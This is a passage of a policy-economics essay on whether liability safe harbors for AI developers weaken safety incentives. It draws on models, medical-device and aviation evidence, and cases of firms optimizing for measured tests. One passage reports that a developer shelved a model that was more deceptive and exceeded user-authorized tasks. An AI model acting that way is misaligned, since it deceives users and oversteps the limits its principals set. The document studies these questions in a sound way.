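where C′ is the cost of the extra unit and q measures how quickly extra care lowers the chance of losing. If the result is positive, the company stops short of x*. If it is negative, the company goes beyond it. When verdicts are very unpredictable, q is small because a little more care hardly affects the outcome, and the company takes too little. When the developer knows roughly where the standard lies, q is large and it takes too much.

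Both outcomes can occur with the four levels of safety. Suppose a developer would pay in full for any accident if it lost in court. It is sure that a court would condemn levels 0 and 1 but not level 3, and it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the court would condemn level 2. Level 2 has an expected cost of $10 million plus 60 percent of $10 million, or $16 million. Level 3 costs $15 million, so the developer chooses it, although level 2 would be better for society.

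Now suppose verdicts are close to random. The developer thinks it would lose 40 percent of the time at level 0, 35 percent at level 1, 30 percent at level 2 and 25 percent at level 3. Its expected costs are $16 million, $12 million, $13 million and about $17 million, respectively, so it chooses level 1.

Immunity at level 2 would correct both mistakes. The overcautious developer would move down from level 3, and the careless one would move up from level 1, because $10 million is less than either now expects to spend. Immunity at level 1 would leave the careless developer where it is and move the overcautious one down two levels. The argument from uncertainty therefore supports a clear standard at the right level, but gives little support to one that is too low.

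Developers might accept a demanding standard in exchange for clarity. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that large, well-advised corporations are willing to accept less advantageous rules if the rules are clear. If developers are too, a legislature need not set a low requirement for protection. Uncertainty may also keep useful products off the market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, give this as their main reason for sometimes shielding companies that comply.

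Developers are less likely to be too cautious if courts follow the rule about the fence. If a court wrongly required level 3, a developer at level 2 would owe only for the $3 million of expected harm that level 3 would have prevented. With a 60 percent chance of that mistake, level 2 costs $11.8 million on average, so the developer has no reason to spend $15 million on level 3. Calfee and Craswell agree that under such a rule uncertainty can only make companies take too little care. Warren Schwartz found no evidence about how often courts get the standard wrong or how those errors affect behavior, and he thought this greatly reduced the theory's practical usefulness.

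### A lenient regulator and a demanding court

A legislature that wants every developer to reach at least level 1 can make that level compulsory and leave negligence law alone, instead of creating a safe harbor. Assuming courts require level 2, everyone knows this, and a careless developer is liable for the whole accident, the choices compare as follows.

| Share of harm the developer expects to pay (r) | Negligence alone | Full immunity at level 1 | Level 1 compulsory, plus negligence |
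|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | Level 0 | Level 0 | Level 1 |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Level 2 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Above 0.5 | Level 2 | Level 1 | Level 2 |

The compulsory requirement does at least as well as the shield for every developer, because it raises careless developers to level 1 without giving careful ones a reason to lower their level. This assumes the legislature can pass and enforce a compulsory rule. A safe harbor may be politically easier because developers want it.

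De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci explain why a modest requirement can raise a company's care above the required level. Under negligence, a company's costs can have two low points, one at due care and another at a much lower level of care, where the company saves on precautions and hopes not to pay for an accident. A company that is poor or hard for victims to sue may prefer the lower level. If a regulator rules that level out, due care may be the cheapest option left.

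The original numbers do not show this effect, because all three options tie at the same value of r. Suppose instead that level 1 costs $6 million and r is 0.22. The developer expects to spend $8.8 million at level 0, $10.4 million at level 1 and $10 million at level 2, so without regulation it chooses level 0. Once level 1 is compulsory, level 2 is the cheapest lawful choice, and the developer exceeds the requirement to avoid being sued. If the legislature had also granted immunity at level 1, the developer would have spent $6 million and stopped there.

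The regulator also doesn't have to set the requirement precisely, since a range of requirements below due care will have the same effect. It can even enforce its rule weakly. With the original costs and an r of 0.2, level 1 costs the developer only $1 million more than level 0 once liability is included, so an expected fine of slightly over $1 million is enough to make it comply. Without liability, the expected fine would have to be more than $5 million. These advantages are considerable in a field where regulators know less than the companies they regulate.

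If careless developers pay only for the harm that due care would have prevented, the jump to level 2 is harder to produce. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci find that it then happens only if precautions make an accident both less likely and less severe, and the company's problem is a lack of money. Monitoring that cuts off an attacker early might be such a precaution for an AI developer.

Kolstad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without relying on bankruptcy or on victims who do not sue. In their model, a compulsory minimum changes what the developer expects from the courts. The developer facing nearly random verdicts chose level 1 partly because it thought there was a 60 percent chance that a court would be satisfied with level 0. If level 1 becomes compulsory, it can rule out such a lenient court. Its estimate of the chance of losing rises from 35 to 87.5 percent at level 1 (35 divided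 by the remaining 40) and from 30 to 75 percent at level 2. The expected cost is now $22.5 million at level 1 and $17.5 million at level 2, so the developer moves up to level 2 even though it already met the new requirement.

This depends on a strong assumption about how the developer revises its expectations, and Kolstad and colleagues warn that their results depend on it. A developer might instead expect juries to treat an official list as a sign of what is reasonable, especially since most US courts admit compliance as evidence. In that case the minimum would make it feel safer at level 1. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment also titled *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, pointed out a gap in the mathematics. A court may set a high standard precisely because the harm was unusually large, so the damages a company pays when it loses may be larger than average.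 Kolstad and colleagues' argument holds if courts award the damages expected before the accident, and if the chance of an accident is unrelated to the court's view of due care.

Kolstad and colleagues conclude that where companies would otherwise take too little care, a legislature should set its safety standard below the socially best level and rely on liability to raise care the rest of the way. If companies already take too much care, a compulsory standard makes matters worse. The standard should be set at the socially best level only if there is no chance of liability, or no chance that courts will set due care at that level.

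A list of tests that is reasonable as a compulsory minimum is therefore too modest once completing it ends liability. To offer full immunity, a legislature must make the list much more demanding, which requires knowing the best level of safety. Shavell assumes in his model that regulators lack this kind of knowledge about risk. Weil and Arnold (2025) make the same point about AI in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They argue that liability lets companies look for effective precautions before anyone has agreed on best practice, and that safe harbors for relatively light measures, such as transparency and outside verification, would greatly weaken the incentive to do anything not expressly required.

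A low compulsory requirement can also backfire if it applies to only one of the companies responsible for a product. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. If the law sets a weak safety minimum for the second company alone, the developer can spend less on safety, knowing that the second company must make up the difference. The finished product may then be less safe than it would have been with no regulation. Suitable minimums for both companies avoid this problem and can leave both better off. Because the backfiring occurs in a model with no liability shield, removing the shield from a bill does not guarantee that its requirements will improve safety.

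### When a ceiling binds

A developer that has met the qualifying requirement takes a further precaution if

s × (expected harm prevented) + m > cost of the precaution.

Here s is the developer's retained liability, the share of the harm it causes that it still expects to pay for after receiving protection, and m is anything else it gains from testing, such as extra sales. For the six-week test, which costs $2 million and prevents $6 million of expected harm, the condition is 6s + m > 2. A developer with nothing else to gain would need to retain more than a third of its liability. Under full immunity, s is zero, so m must exceed $2 million.

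A requirement therefore acts as a ceiling, and lowers safety, only under several conditions:

- The developer would have done more without the shield. In the example, this means an r above 0.5 under strict liability, or above 0.25 under negligence if it is liable for the whole accident.
- It accepts the protection and receives it. A shield that costs more than the liability it removes has no effect.
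- The protection covers the accident in question so fully that s is close to zero.
- The requirement stays the same while better precautions become available. If a certifier adds the six-week test to its list, the developer has to run it to keep its certificate.
- The developer knows what will satisfy the certifier. If it is unsure, it may do somewhat more than necessary to be certain of passing, for the same reason that companies overcomply with uncertain courts.
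- Its other reasons for taking further precautions are worth less than the precautions cost.

The last condition is the hardest to judge. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on a developer's system and bear some of the cost when it is unsafe. In the model, these companies will pay more for a safer system, so the developer can profit from improving safety, and competition among its customers generally increases its investment in safety. In the example, a fully protected developer at level 1 would still move to level 2 if its customers would pay more than $5 million extra for the safer system.

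But customers pay for the kinds of safety that matter to them. A bank that uses a model for its correspondence has good reason to care whether the model leaks account details, and much less reason to care whether a stranger could use it to black out a city. A shield that covers the companies using certified systems, as the first version of California's SB 813 did, can weaken even the bank's concern about leaks. Those companies would have less to lose from an unsafe model, so they would pay less for a safer one.

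A developer's reputation also depends partly on the courts. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the reputational damage from a lawsuit can deter a company more than the money it has to pay. Part of that damage comes from what plaintiffs uncover. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, has accused OpenAI of rushing the product to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. If a shield stopped such suits at the outset, plaintiffs would have less reason and less power to investigate what a developer knew, so m could fall along with s.

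## Whether liability makes firms do more than a regulator requires

A safe harbor can weaken safety only if fear of lawsuits makes companies take precautions that no regulator demands. Courts have decided too few AI cases to show how strong that fear is among AI developers. But companies in other industries have faced both regulation and lawsuits for decades. In two of those industries, medical devices and small aircraft, a change in the law suddenly ended many of the lawsuits while regulation continued, and researchers have compared what companies and their customers did before and after.

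### Medical devices after *Riegel*

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews high-risk medical devices in one of two ways. For premarket approval, the manufacturer of a product such as a replacement heart valve submits its studies, design, manufacturing methods and proposed label, and the agency decides whether there is reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Under the lighter 510(k) process, the manufacturer only has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most new high-risk devices still went through 510(k) in 2012, according to *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, a Congressional Research Service briefing.

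In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a catheter that had premarket approval. A 1976 federal statute forbids states to set safety requirements for devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court held, 8–1, that liability under state law amounts to such a requirement. An injured patient therefore generally cannot sue a manufacturer for failing to design, test or label an approved device more carefully. The Court reasoned that a jury sees the harm from a dangerous design but not the patients who benefited from it. Devices that reached the market through a less demanding review received no such protection.

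Patients can still sue a manufacturer that broke a federal rule, but these "parallel" claims are hard to win. Goodwin, a law firm that defends manufacturers, describes one court that rejected claims based on the FDA's general quality rules because those rules were too flexible. It also describes one that required proof that the violation caused the defect and that the defect caused the injury. A manufacturer with premarket approval therefore remains liable for falling short of the federal requirement but has little legal reason to exceed it.

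The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a manufacturer needs the FDA's permission for most changes that affect a device's safety, whereas a certified AI developer could run the six-week test without anyone's permission.

*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) examines whether manufacturers responded to their new protection. It compares the change in approvals for high-risk product categories after the decision with the change for low-risk categories, where the protection was worth less. Approvals rose in the high-risk categories relative to the low-risk ones, and the paper concludes that companies are sensitive to the liability the Court removed.

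This is good evidence that liability affects what companies sell, but weaker evidence about how carefully they test. The extra approvals may have been for devices too dangerous to sell while patients could sue, or for valuable treatments that lawsuits had kept off the market. Some manufacturers may also have chosen the stricter review to earn the protection, which is how supporters of AI safe harbors expect developers to react. Gentry and McMichael found that doctors also changed how they used devices, and consider this consistent with liability moving from manufacturers to doctors. If a shield for AI developers similarly moved liability to the hospitals and banks that use their models, those customers might become more demanding.

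*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) comes closer to testing whether lawsuits make products safer. It covers 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020 and matches their FDA applications in about 2,000 product categories with 37 large groups of federal lawsuits, which contained about 215,000 cases against 16 of the companies. All the companies already had to satisfy the FDA, so any further gain in safety would suggest that lawsuits added something to regulation.

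Galasso and Luo found such a gain in the reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths that each new device later generated. For devices that a company introduced during a lawsuit over the same product category, the share of reports involving injury or death was 21 percentage points lower than for those it had introduced before the lawsuit. For devices introduced after the lawsuit ended, it was 47 points lower. The number of serious reports also fell. While the lawsuits lasted, companies shifted their research towards safety. The share of their patents that concerned safety rose by 1.7 percentage points in the affected fields, then returned to its earlier level. Across the whole sample, that share was about 6.6 percent.

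These figures do not show that fewer patients were harmed. Galasso and Luo did not know how many people used each device, so a fall in serious reports could partly reflect lower sales. Doctors may also have avoided using devices from a litigated category on their sickest patients, which would make those devices look safer than they were. Galasso and Luo acknowledge both problems. The lawsuits were also concentrated in just 28 product categories.

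*Riegel* did reduce litigation. Galasso and Luo compared devices with premarket approval to high-risk devices that had gone through the lighter process. After 2008, the chance that a company was fighting one of these large groups of lawsuits over a given product category in a given year fell by 3.1 percentage points more for the approved devices. If lawsuits lead to safer designs, *Riegel* probably removed some of the pressure to improve them. But neither study measured whether approved devices became more dangerous to patients after 2008, so the harm that critics of the decision feared is still an inference.

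Manufacturers can also cite the same data against liability. During a lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, a company was about 40 percent less likely to apply for FDA clearance or approval of a new device in the affected category. Competitors selling the same type of device also applied less often, though their decline was smaller. Applications recovered from around the second year after the litigation ended, and the decline did not spread to neighboring categories. After *Riegel*, the decline disappeared for devices with premarket approval. Galasso and Luo suggest this was because the lawsuits that survived had less to do with design.

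A company's response to a lawsuit is also a different matter from its response to the threat of one, and a safe harbor would change both. As evidence about the threat, Galasso and Luo cite their earlier finding that inventors patented fewer medical devices after states reduced doctors' liability. Doctors apparently became less interested in devices that reduce risk once they had less to fear from lawsuits. A study of large US companies in the 1980s found that those with higher liability insurance premiums spent more on research. Neither result is specific to safety testing, but both are evidence against the idea that liability mainly stops companies from innovating.

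### An old device and its corrected version

In December 2002 the FDA approved Medtronic's Marquis 7230, an implantable defibrillator that corrects dangerous heart rhythms. Laboratory tests later showed that its battery could short-circuit and drain rapidly, which might kill the patient. Medtronic changed the design, and the FDA approved the corrected version in October 2003, but the company kept selling the original. Joseph Blunt received an original model in May 2004. In February 2005 Medtronic warned doctors about the battery. Blunt soon had the device surgically removed, although it had never malfunctioned, and he and his wife sued over the second operation.

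In *Joseph Blunt, Sr. v. Medtronic, Inc* (2009), the Wisconsin Supreme Court followed *Riegel* and held that federal law barred the suit. The Blunts argued that the original device had lost its protection once the FDA approved a better one. The court answered that an approval lasts until the FDA withdraws it, and that approving a new version does not withdraw approval of the old one, so Medtronic was free to sell either.

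Under ordinary negligence law, the Blunts could have argued that a reasonable company would have stopped selling the original when it had a safer replacement ready. They might have lost, because both sides accepted that only about 1 device in 10,000 would fail, and none had failed outside the laboratory. But under *Riegel*, no jury could consider the question. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley agreed that she had to follow the Supreme Court but objected to its "mandatory adherence to a regulatory standard that may be substandard". She cited a January 2009 letter in which nine FDA scientists accused managers of ordering staff to accept unsound evidence about devices.

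Medtronic's conduct supports both sides of the argument. It found and corrected the fault even though most federal appeals courts to consider the question had already ruled that premarket approval blocked such suits. Its reasons may have included its duty to report dangers to the FDA, its reputation and concern for patients. But those reasons did not lead it to withdraw the older product, and after *Riegel*, negligence law gave it no reason to do so either.

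AI developers often offer several versions of a model at once, so they could face the same choice. Ohio's HB 628 would deal with part of the problem, since a developer that hid a known weakness from its certifier could lose its protection. But a developer that disclosed the weakness could keep selling the older model and keep the presumption against liability, as long as the certifier did not order it to act.

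### Aircraft owners and doctors

Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act in 1994, after concerns about lawsuits had led Cessna and Beech to stop making small aircraft. The act barred product liability claims against manufacturers over aircraft that had fewer than 20 seats and were more than 18 years old. By 2001 a typical manufacturer faced about 80 lawsuits a year, down from as many as 900 in the early 1980s.

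*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) uses an aircraft's eighteenth birthday to estimate the effect of liability on accidents. The owner loses the right to sue the manufacturer on that day, but the aircraft does not suddenly become more or less sturdy. Tabarrok's own summary, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), reports that the end of liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6 percent.

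This result is consistent with the view that liability makes products safer because, as Helland and Tabarrok (2008) explain in an earlier version of their paper, the manufacturer had already made its safety decisions when it built the aircraft. They found that pilots and owners became more careful once they could no longer sue. Pilots and owners flew less often, and less often at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The study could not show whether manufacturers would put less effort into the safety of new aircraft, although Helland and Tabarrok's theoretical model predicts that a manufacturer facing less liability will do so.

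If a business could not sue the developer of an AI model it uses, it might respond as the pilots did, by checking the model's work more carefully. People who lose their electricity after a stranger misuses a model have no similar precautions to take. The aviation result is therefore relevant to harm that users suffer, but it is weak evidence about harm to outsiders, which is the main concern with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

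Nelson and Drews (2008) make a more serious argument against heavy liability in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*. Small-aircraft manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, which Nelson and Drews say reduced sales of new planes by 90 percent. Owners kept flying their old planes, and the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some buyers to choose homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

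AI customers could similarly keep using an older, less safe model if liability delayed its successor, or switch to a freely downloadable one from a developer that US courts would struggle to reach. Whether they would depends on how much liability developers face. The aviation figures come from a period of very high costs under strict liability, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a negligence rule that a developer can satisfy by testing properly.

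Proposals to protect doctors are closer in form to the AI bills. A doctor who followed recognized clinical guidelines would have a safe harbor against malpractice claims. In 2014 Kachalia and colleagues published a study of how such a law would have affected 266 claims closed in Oregon between 2002 and 2009. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor* reports that the law would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor in only 1 percent of the claims. The researchers thought that the law might improve patient safety more than it reduced doctors' legal bills.

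One likely reason the effect is tiny is that guidelines cover few of the decisions that patients dispute in court. If so, a safe harbor tied to a narrow list of guidelines would leave most of the liability in place, so it would barely weaken doctors' incentive to take care but would also give them little reason to join. The result applies much better to Ohio's approach, which protects a developer only against the specific risks that a certifier has checked, than to Ball's proposal to cover all misuse by customers.

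A more basic limitation of the Oregon study is that Kachalia and colleagues applied an imaginary law to past cases, so they could not observe how doctors would have practiced under it. *Defensive Medicine*, a 2019 review, found no guideline-based safe harbor laws then in force that could test the idea.

### Uncertain risks and very large losses

Weil and Arnold base their defense of liability on incentives rather than experience in other industries. Under liability, a company pays according to the harm that occurs or that it expects to occur, so legislators can agree on the rule even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. A developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated can act on that view and bear the cost if it is wrong. A court also knows more about the risk when it decides a case than a regulator could have known when the developer released the model.

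They consider these advantages greatest for extreme risks and for harm to outsiders, who have no contract with the developer and so cannot use one to bargain over safety. They accept that limiting liability may be justified in a field such as healthcare, where patients often suffer injuries even when doctors take proper care. They also argue that insurance cannot replace liability, because an insurer has a reason to measure a developer's risks and charge less for safer practices only if it may have to pay when something goes wrong.

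These arguments are strongest for mid-sized accidents. A large developer might be able to pay $3 billion in damages for an attack on a power company, but no company could compensate the victims of a global pandemic. Because a developer cannot lose more than it owns, liability is weakest for some of the extreme risks that Weil and Arnold most want it to cover. Weil acknowledges that ordinary damages are insufficient for risks that companies cannot insure, and has proposed a separate framework for them.

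Schwartzstein and Shleifer point out that limited assets are mainly a problem with small firms, whereas regulators often deal with large corporations that have ample resources and insurance. Liability is therefore more useful against established AI developers than against a startup with a powerful model and little money. Even where liability is weak, its weakness is a poor argument for a safe harbor. Removing a small incentive to prevent a catastrophe does less damage, but compulsory rules or some other means are still needed to prevent the catastrophe.

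Victims must also be able to trace the harm to the developer. Weil and Arnold expect this to be generally feasible for AI, unlike for climate damage, to which countless emitters contribute. That seems right if a car running certified driving software hits a pedestrian, but it is much less certain if a criminal consults several models and a few textbooks, then deletes the conversations.

A company can expect little pressure from liability over dangers that injured people and their lawyers never hear about, as the medical device industry shows. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let some manufacturers report malfunctions and injuries in quarterly summaries that it did not publish, and it received 5.8 million reports this way. Galasso and Luo found that publicly available reports made litigation more likely, while additional hidden reports did not.

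### When complete protection could be the best policy

The most careful economic case for a complete shield assumes that courts' mistakes drive useful companies out of business. In Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, some companies have products that are already safe enough, while others should take a further precaution, and courts sometimes confuse the two. A company with a safe product may then not sell it, for fear of losing a lawsuit it deserves to win. This matters most when a product benefits society more than its maker, as a new medicine may, because the maker has less to gain by staying in the market. A regulator can help by examining products in advance and shielding those it judges safe from lawsuits.

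Regulators make mistakes too. In the model, some companies that should take the precaution receive protection and therefore leave it out. Schwartzstein and Shleifer thus accept that a shield can lower safety, but they weigh that loss against the benefit of having more useful products. Let b be the product's benefit to society before any accidents, π the chance of an accident if an unsafe product lacks the precaution, and h the harm the accident would do. If a shield is worth having at all, it should be complete when

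b ≥ πh.

If πh is at most b, even an unsafe product made without the precaution does at least as much good as harm. If πh is greater than b, companies that pass the regulator's review should still face lawsuits, but with lower damages than other companies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI model would bring society $500 million in benefits and that an unsafe version without the precaution has a 5 percent chance of causing an accident. If the accident cost $1 billion, the expected harm would be $50 million, and complete protection from liability would be justified under the theory. If it cost $20 billion, the expected harm would be $1 billion, and complete protection would be too generous. The theoretical case for protection is therefore stronger for useful products with moderate risks than for those that could cause a catastrophe. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that complete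 protection might suit vaccines and other medicines, but not airplanes.

Their conclusion also requires a regulator that is good enough at telling safe products from unsafe ones, and a government that cannot subsidize useful companies instead. If companies already capture the full social benefit of their products, courts alone can produce the best result and there is no case for a shield. It is debatable whether AI developers, which compete hard to release new models, are building too few of them.

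Another limitation matters more for testing. In the model, everyone already knows about the precaution, and the only question is whether a company should take it. Critics of AI safe harbors worry that developers will stop looking for precautions that nobody has thought of yet. The model cannot be used to estimate how large that loss would be.

Lawsuits can still drive companies out of a market, as Galasso and Luo found in an earlier study of jaw implants. After the manufacturer went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants. Large suppliers, which faced huge potential liability for small expected profits, then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants, and innovation in those products fell sharply. This supports Ball's complaint that victims will sue the richest company involved, even if another company built the harmful product. The case is less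 relevant to a developer whose models are its main business.

### Whether liability discourages looking for danger

A company may avoid exposing problems in its products because visible problems tend to attract lawsuits. Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages AI developers from investigating risks, and evidence from the device industry gives this worry some support. Galasso and Luo found that companies' applications for new products dropped soon after a lawsuit began and stayed low until it ended, however long it lasted. If the companies had only needed time to develop safer products, applications should have recovered during the longer lawsuits. People in the industry told Galasso and Luo that companies feared a new design would help persuade a court that the old one was defective.

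This is evidence that litigation delays the sale of improved products, but the rise in safety patents during lawsuits suggests that companies kept studying what went wrong. Galasso and Luo also found no signs that companies used the FDA's unpublished reports to conceal the worst cases. Companies whose devices caused more deaths and injuries filed fewer unpublished reports, after adjusting for the total number of problems, partly because the FDA's rules kept many serious cases out of that system. The worry about deliberate ignorance is reasonable, but these data do not show that it is widespread.

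Under negligence law, a developer that skipped the six-week test can argue that it did not know about a problem, but the court may ask what a reasonable developer would have found out. Under a full shield, the court no longer asks this, so fear of liability gives the developer no reason to look for problems. Finding one can still be expensive, because the developer may have to tell its certifier, delay a release or withdraw a product.

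According to the Congressional Research Service, opponents of the liability shield for medical devices made a similar argument. They pointed out that the FDA depends on manufacturers for much of its information and that lawsuits have uncovered dangers the agency missed. A manufacturer could discover a fault before the FDA did and remain protected in the meantime. If a legislature wants developers to test without fear of creating evidence against themselves, it could protect the findings they disclose without excusing developers who ignore those findings.

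### Reputation and internal standards

Supporters of *Riegel* replied that market pressure would force companies to improve their devices even if patients could not sue. Galasso and Luo cite some evidence for this from their earlier research on CT scanner accidents. Heavy media coverage of the accidents led to more innovation across the industry, especially in features that reduce the risk from radiation. Hospitals could see the danger in the news and choose a safer scanner. An AI developer would feel much less of this pressure over a weakness that only its own testers could have found.

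Some companies also hold back products that fail their own tests. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI gave up a planned release in a highly competitive market, which suggests that developers sometimes do more than the law demands.

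The decision does not show what OpenAI would have done under a safe harbor. The company was still exposed to ordinary lawsuits, and Adam Raine's family had already accused it of rushing a product to market. Customers also have reasons to avoid an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Concern for safety, fear of liability and commercial interest all favored the same decision, and an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed.

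Internal standards are less likely to lead a company to run the six-week test, because the test would mostly benefit outsiders who might never learn it had been possible. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. A company under that pressure can relax its own standards. If it had complete protection from liability and still met the requirement to qualify for it, someone injured as a result would have no claim.

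## Improving only what the required tests measure

A company can also direct all of its safety spending at the results that earn it protection, without cutting its safety budget. Suppose the required tests include 500 harmful requests that a model must refuse, and the developer has $10 million for safety. It could spend $2 million of that on the six-week test, but it spends everything on raising the model's refusal rate from 97 to 99.9 percent. Its score improves, but the model still helps someone who splits an attack on a power company into harmless-looking steps.

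If a developer does only the minimum, a legislature can raise the minimum. But raising the pass mark may not work when the developer is neglecting whatever the required tests leave out, and may make it neglect those things even more.

### How a reward for one task draws effort from another

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of its examples, critics of a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores expected teachers to concentrate on the basic skills in the exam at the expense of curiosity and creative thinking.

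A simplified version of the model can describe an AI developer. Let t₁ be its effort on the listed tests and t₂ its effort on other safety work. Each unit of effort earns it a₁ or a₂ respectively, in the form of legal protection, avoided damages or extra sales. Its costs are

½t₁² + ½t₂² + kt₁t₂.

Here k measures how much the two kinds of work get in each other's way, for instance because the same specialists do both. If k is between 0 and 1, the developer gains most by choosing

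t₁ = (a₁ − ka₂) / (1 − k²) and t₂ = (a₂ − ka₁) / (1 − k²),

as long as neither is negative.

Suppose k is 0.5 and both rewards are 6. The developer puts 4 units of effort into each kind of work. If the reward for the listed tests rises to 9, its effort on them doubles to 8 and its effort on everything else falls to 2, even though the reward for the other work stays the same. Total effort rises from 8 to 10, so anyone who looked only at the safety budget would see an improvement.

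A safe harbor would also lower a₂, because part of the reward for unlisted work is avoiding liability. If a₂ fell from 6 to 4.5 while a₁ stayed at 9, the developer would do no unlisted work.

The result depends heavily on k. If separate teams with separate budgets do the two kinds of work, k may be close to zero, so that rewarding one has little or no effect on the other. If tools that engineers build for the listed tests make other testing easier, k could be negative. A developer can also hire more people, while a teacher has a fixed number of hours, so k may be lower for developers than for the workers in the original theory. But hiring will not help much if only a few specialists can do this kind of testing.

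Holmstrom and Milgrom used their model to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. In the simplified version, let v₁ and v₂ be what a unit of each kind of work is worth to society. If the legislature can change only the reward for the listed tests, and the developer still does some of both kinds of work, the best reward is

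a₁ = v₁ − k(v₂ − a₂).

Suppose both kinds of work are worth 10 and k is 0.5. If a₂, the reward for unlisted work, is 6, the best reward for passing the listed tests is 8. If a₂ falls to 5, the best reward falls to 7.5. A legislature that weakens the reward for unlisted work should therefore also weaken the reward for passing the listed tests. A full shield instead offers a large reward for passing and removes much of the reward for everything else.

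### The passenger side of the car

Car manufacturers have for decades designed cars to do well in published safety tests. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US auto insurers fund, crashes new vehicles and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In its long-running frontal test, 40 percent of the vehicle's width hits a barrier. By 2012 nearly every vehicle earned a good rating, yet drivers still died in frontal crashes. About a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of these well-rated vehicles involved only a front corner, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

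That year IIHS added a test for such crashes. The vehicle hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour with only 25 percent of its front, on the driver's side, so the impact largely misses its main front structure. Claims Journal (2012) reported the first results, for 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars. Two were rated good, one acceptable and four marginal. The other four, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4, were rated poor.

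By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response to the new test, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). To find out whether front passengers had benefited too, IIHS engineers ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings.

Only the Hyundai Tucson again reached the standard for a good rating. The Buick Encore, Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 were acceptable, the Nissan Rogue and Subaru Forester were marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 was poor. The maximum intrusion into the RAV4's cabin was 13 inches greater on the passenger side than on the driver's side. Its door also opened, which in a real crash could let the passenger be thrown out. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) attributes the different ratings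 mainly to greater intrusion on the passenger side.

Seven vehicles are a small sample, and some of the differences had innocent explanations. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that meant improving more vehicles quickly, because cars always have a driver but often carry no passenger. The structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals may also strengthen the driver's side. The Encore's structure performed almost identically on both sides, but the car missed a good rating because a dummy's head slid between two airbags.

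The CX-5, Rogue, Forester and RAV4 were the other four vehicles whose structures fell short by a clear margin. The CX-5 and Forester looked the same on both sides even after engineers removed the bumper covers, so a careful buyer could not have seen the difference.

IIHS also ran the older 40 percent test on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. Becky Mueller, who led the study, pointed out that countries where the driver sits on the right run that test on the other side of the car, so automakers have a reason to protect both sides. Only IIHS ran the corner test, so "there isn't the same incentive for symmetrical design."

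The comparison includes no passenger-side results from before 2012, so it does not show that passengers became less safe after that year. Manufacturers may have strengthened the driver side and left the passenger side as it was. That would be a milder failure than the one in the theory, where effort on the unmeasured task falls.

### Car emissions in the laboratory and on the road

Since 2009 the European Union has limited the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, as measured in official laboratory tests. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that emissions on the road exceeded the official test values by 4 percent for cars registered in 2001 and by about 37 percent for those registered in 2016.

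A more realistic test, which began to replace the old one in 2017, narrowed the gap considerably, but the gap has started to grow again. On-board meters show that it rose from 18 percent for cars registered in 2021 to 19 percent for cars registered in 2023. Fuel records that drivers enter on a German website give a lower figure, 11 to 12 percent, with a similar upward trend. Neither series includes plug-in hybrids. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reports European Commission figures for 2021 of 23.7 percent for petrol cars and 18.1 percent for diesels. The size of the gap therefore depends on the data and the method.

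A gap between official and real-world emissions can arise even if manufacturers did not design cars to do well in the laboratory, since no laboratory can reproduce every journey. The official test for plug-in hybrids assumes that owners drive on electricity much more often than they do, and those registered in 2023 emitted on average about five times their official value. But the gap has grown, which would not have happened if the test had only understated emissions by a constant percentage.

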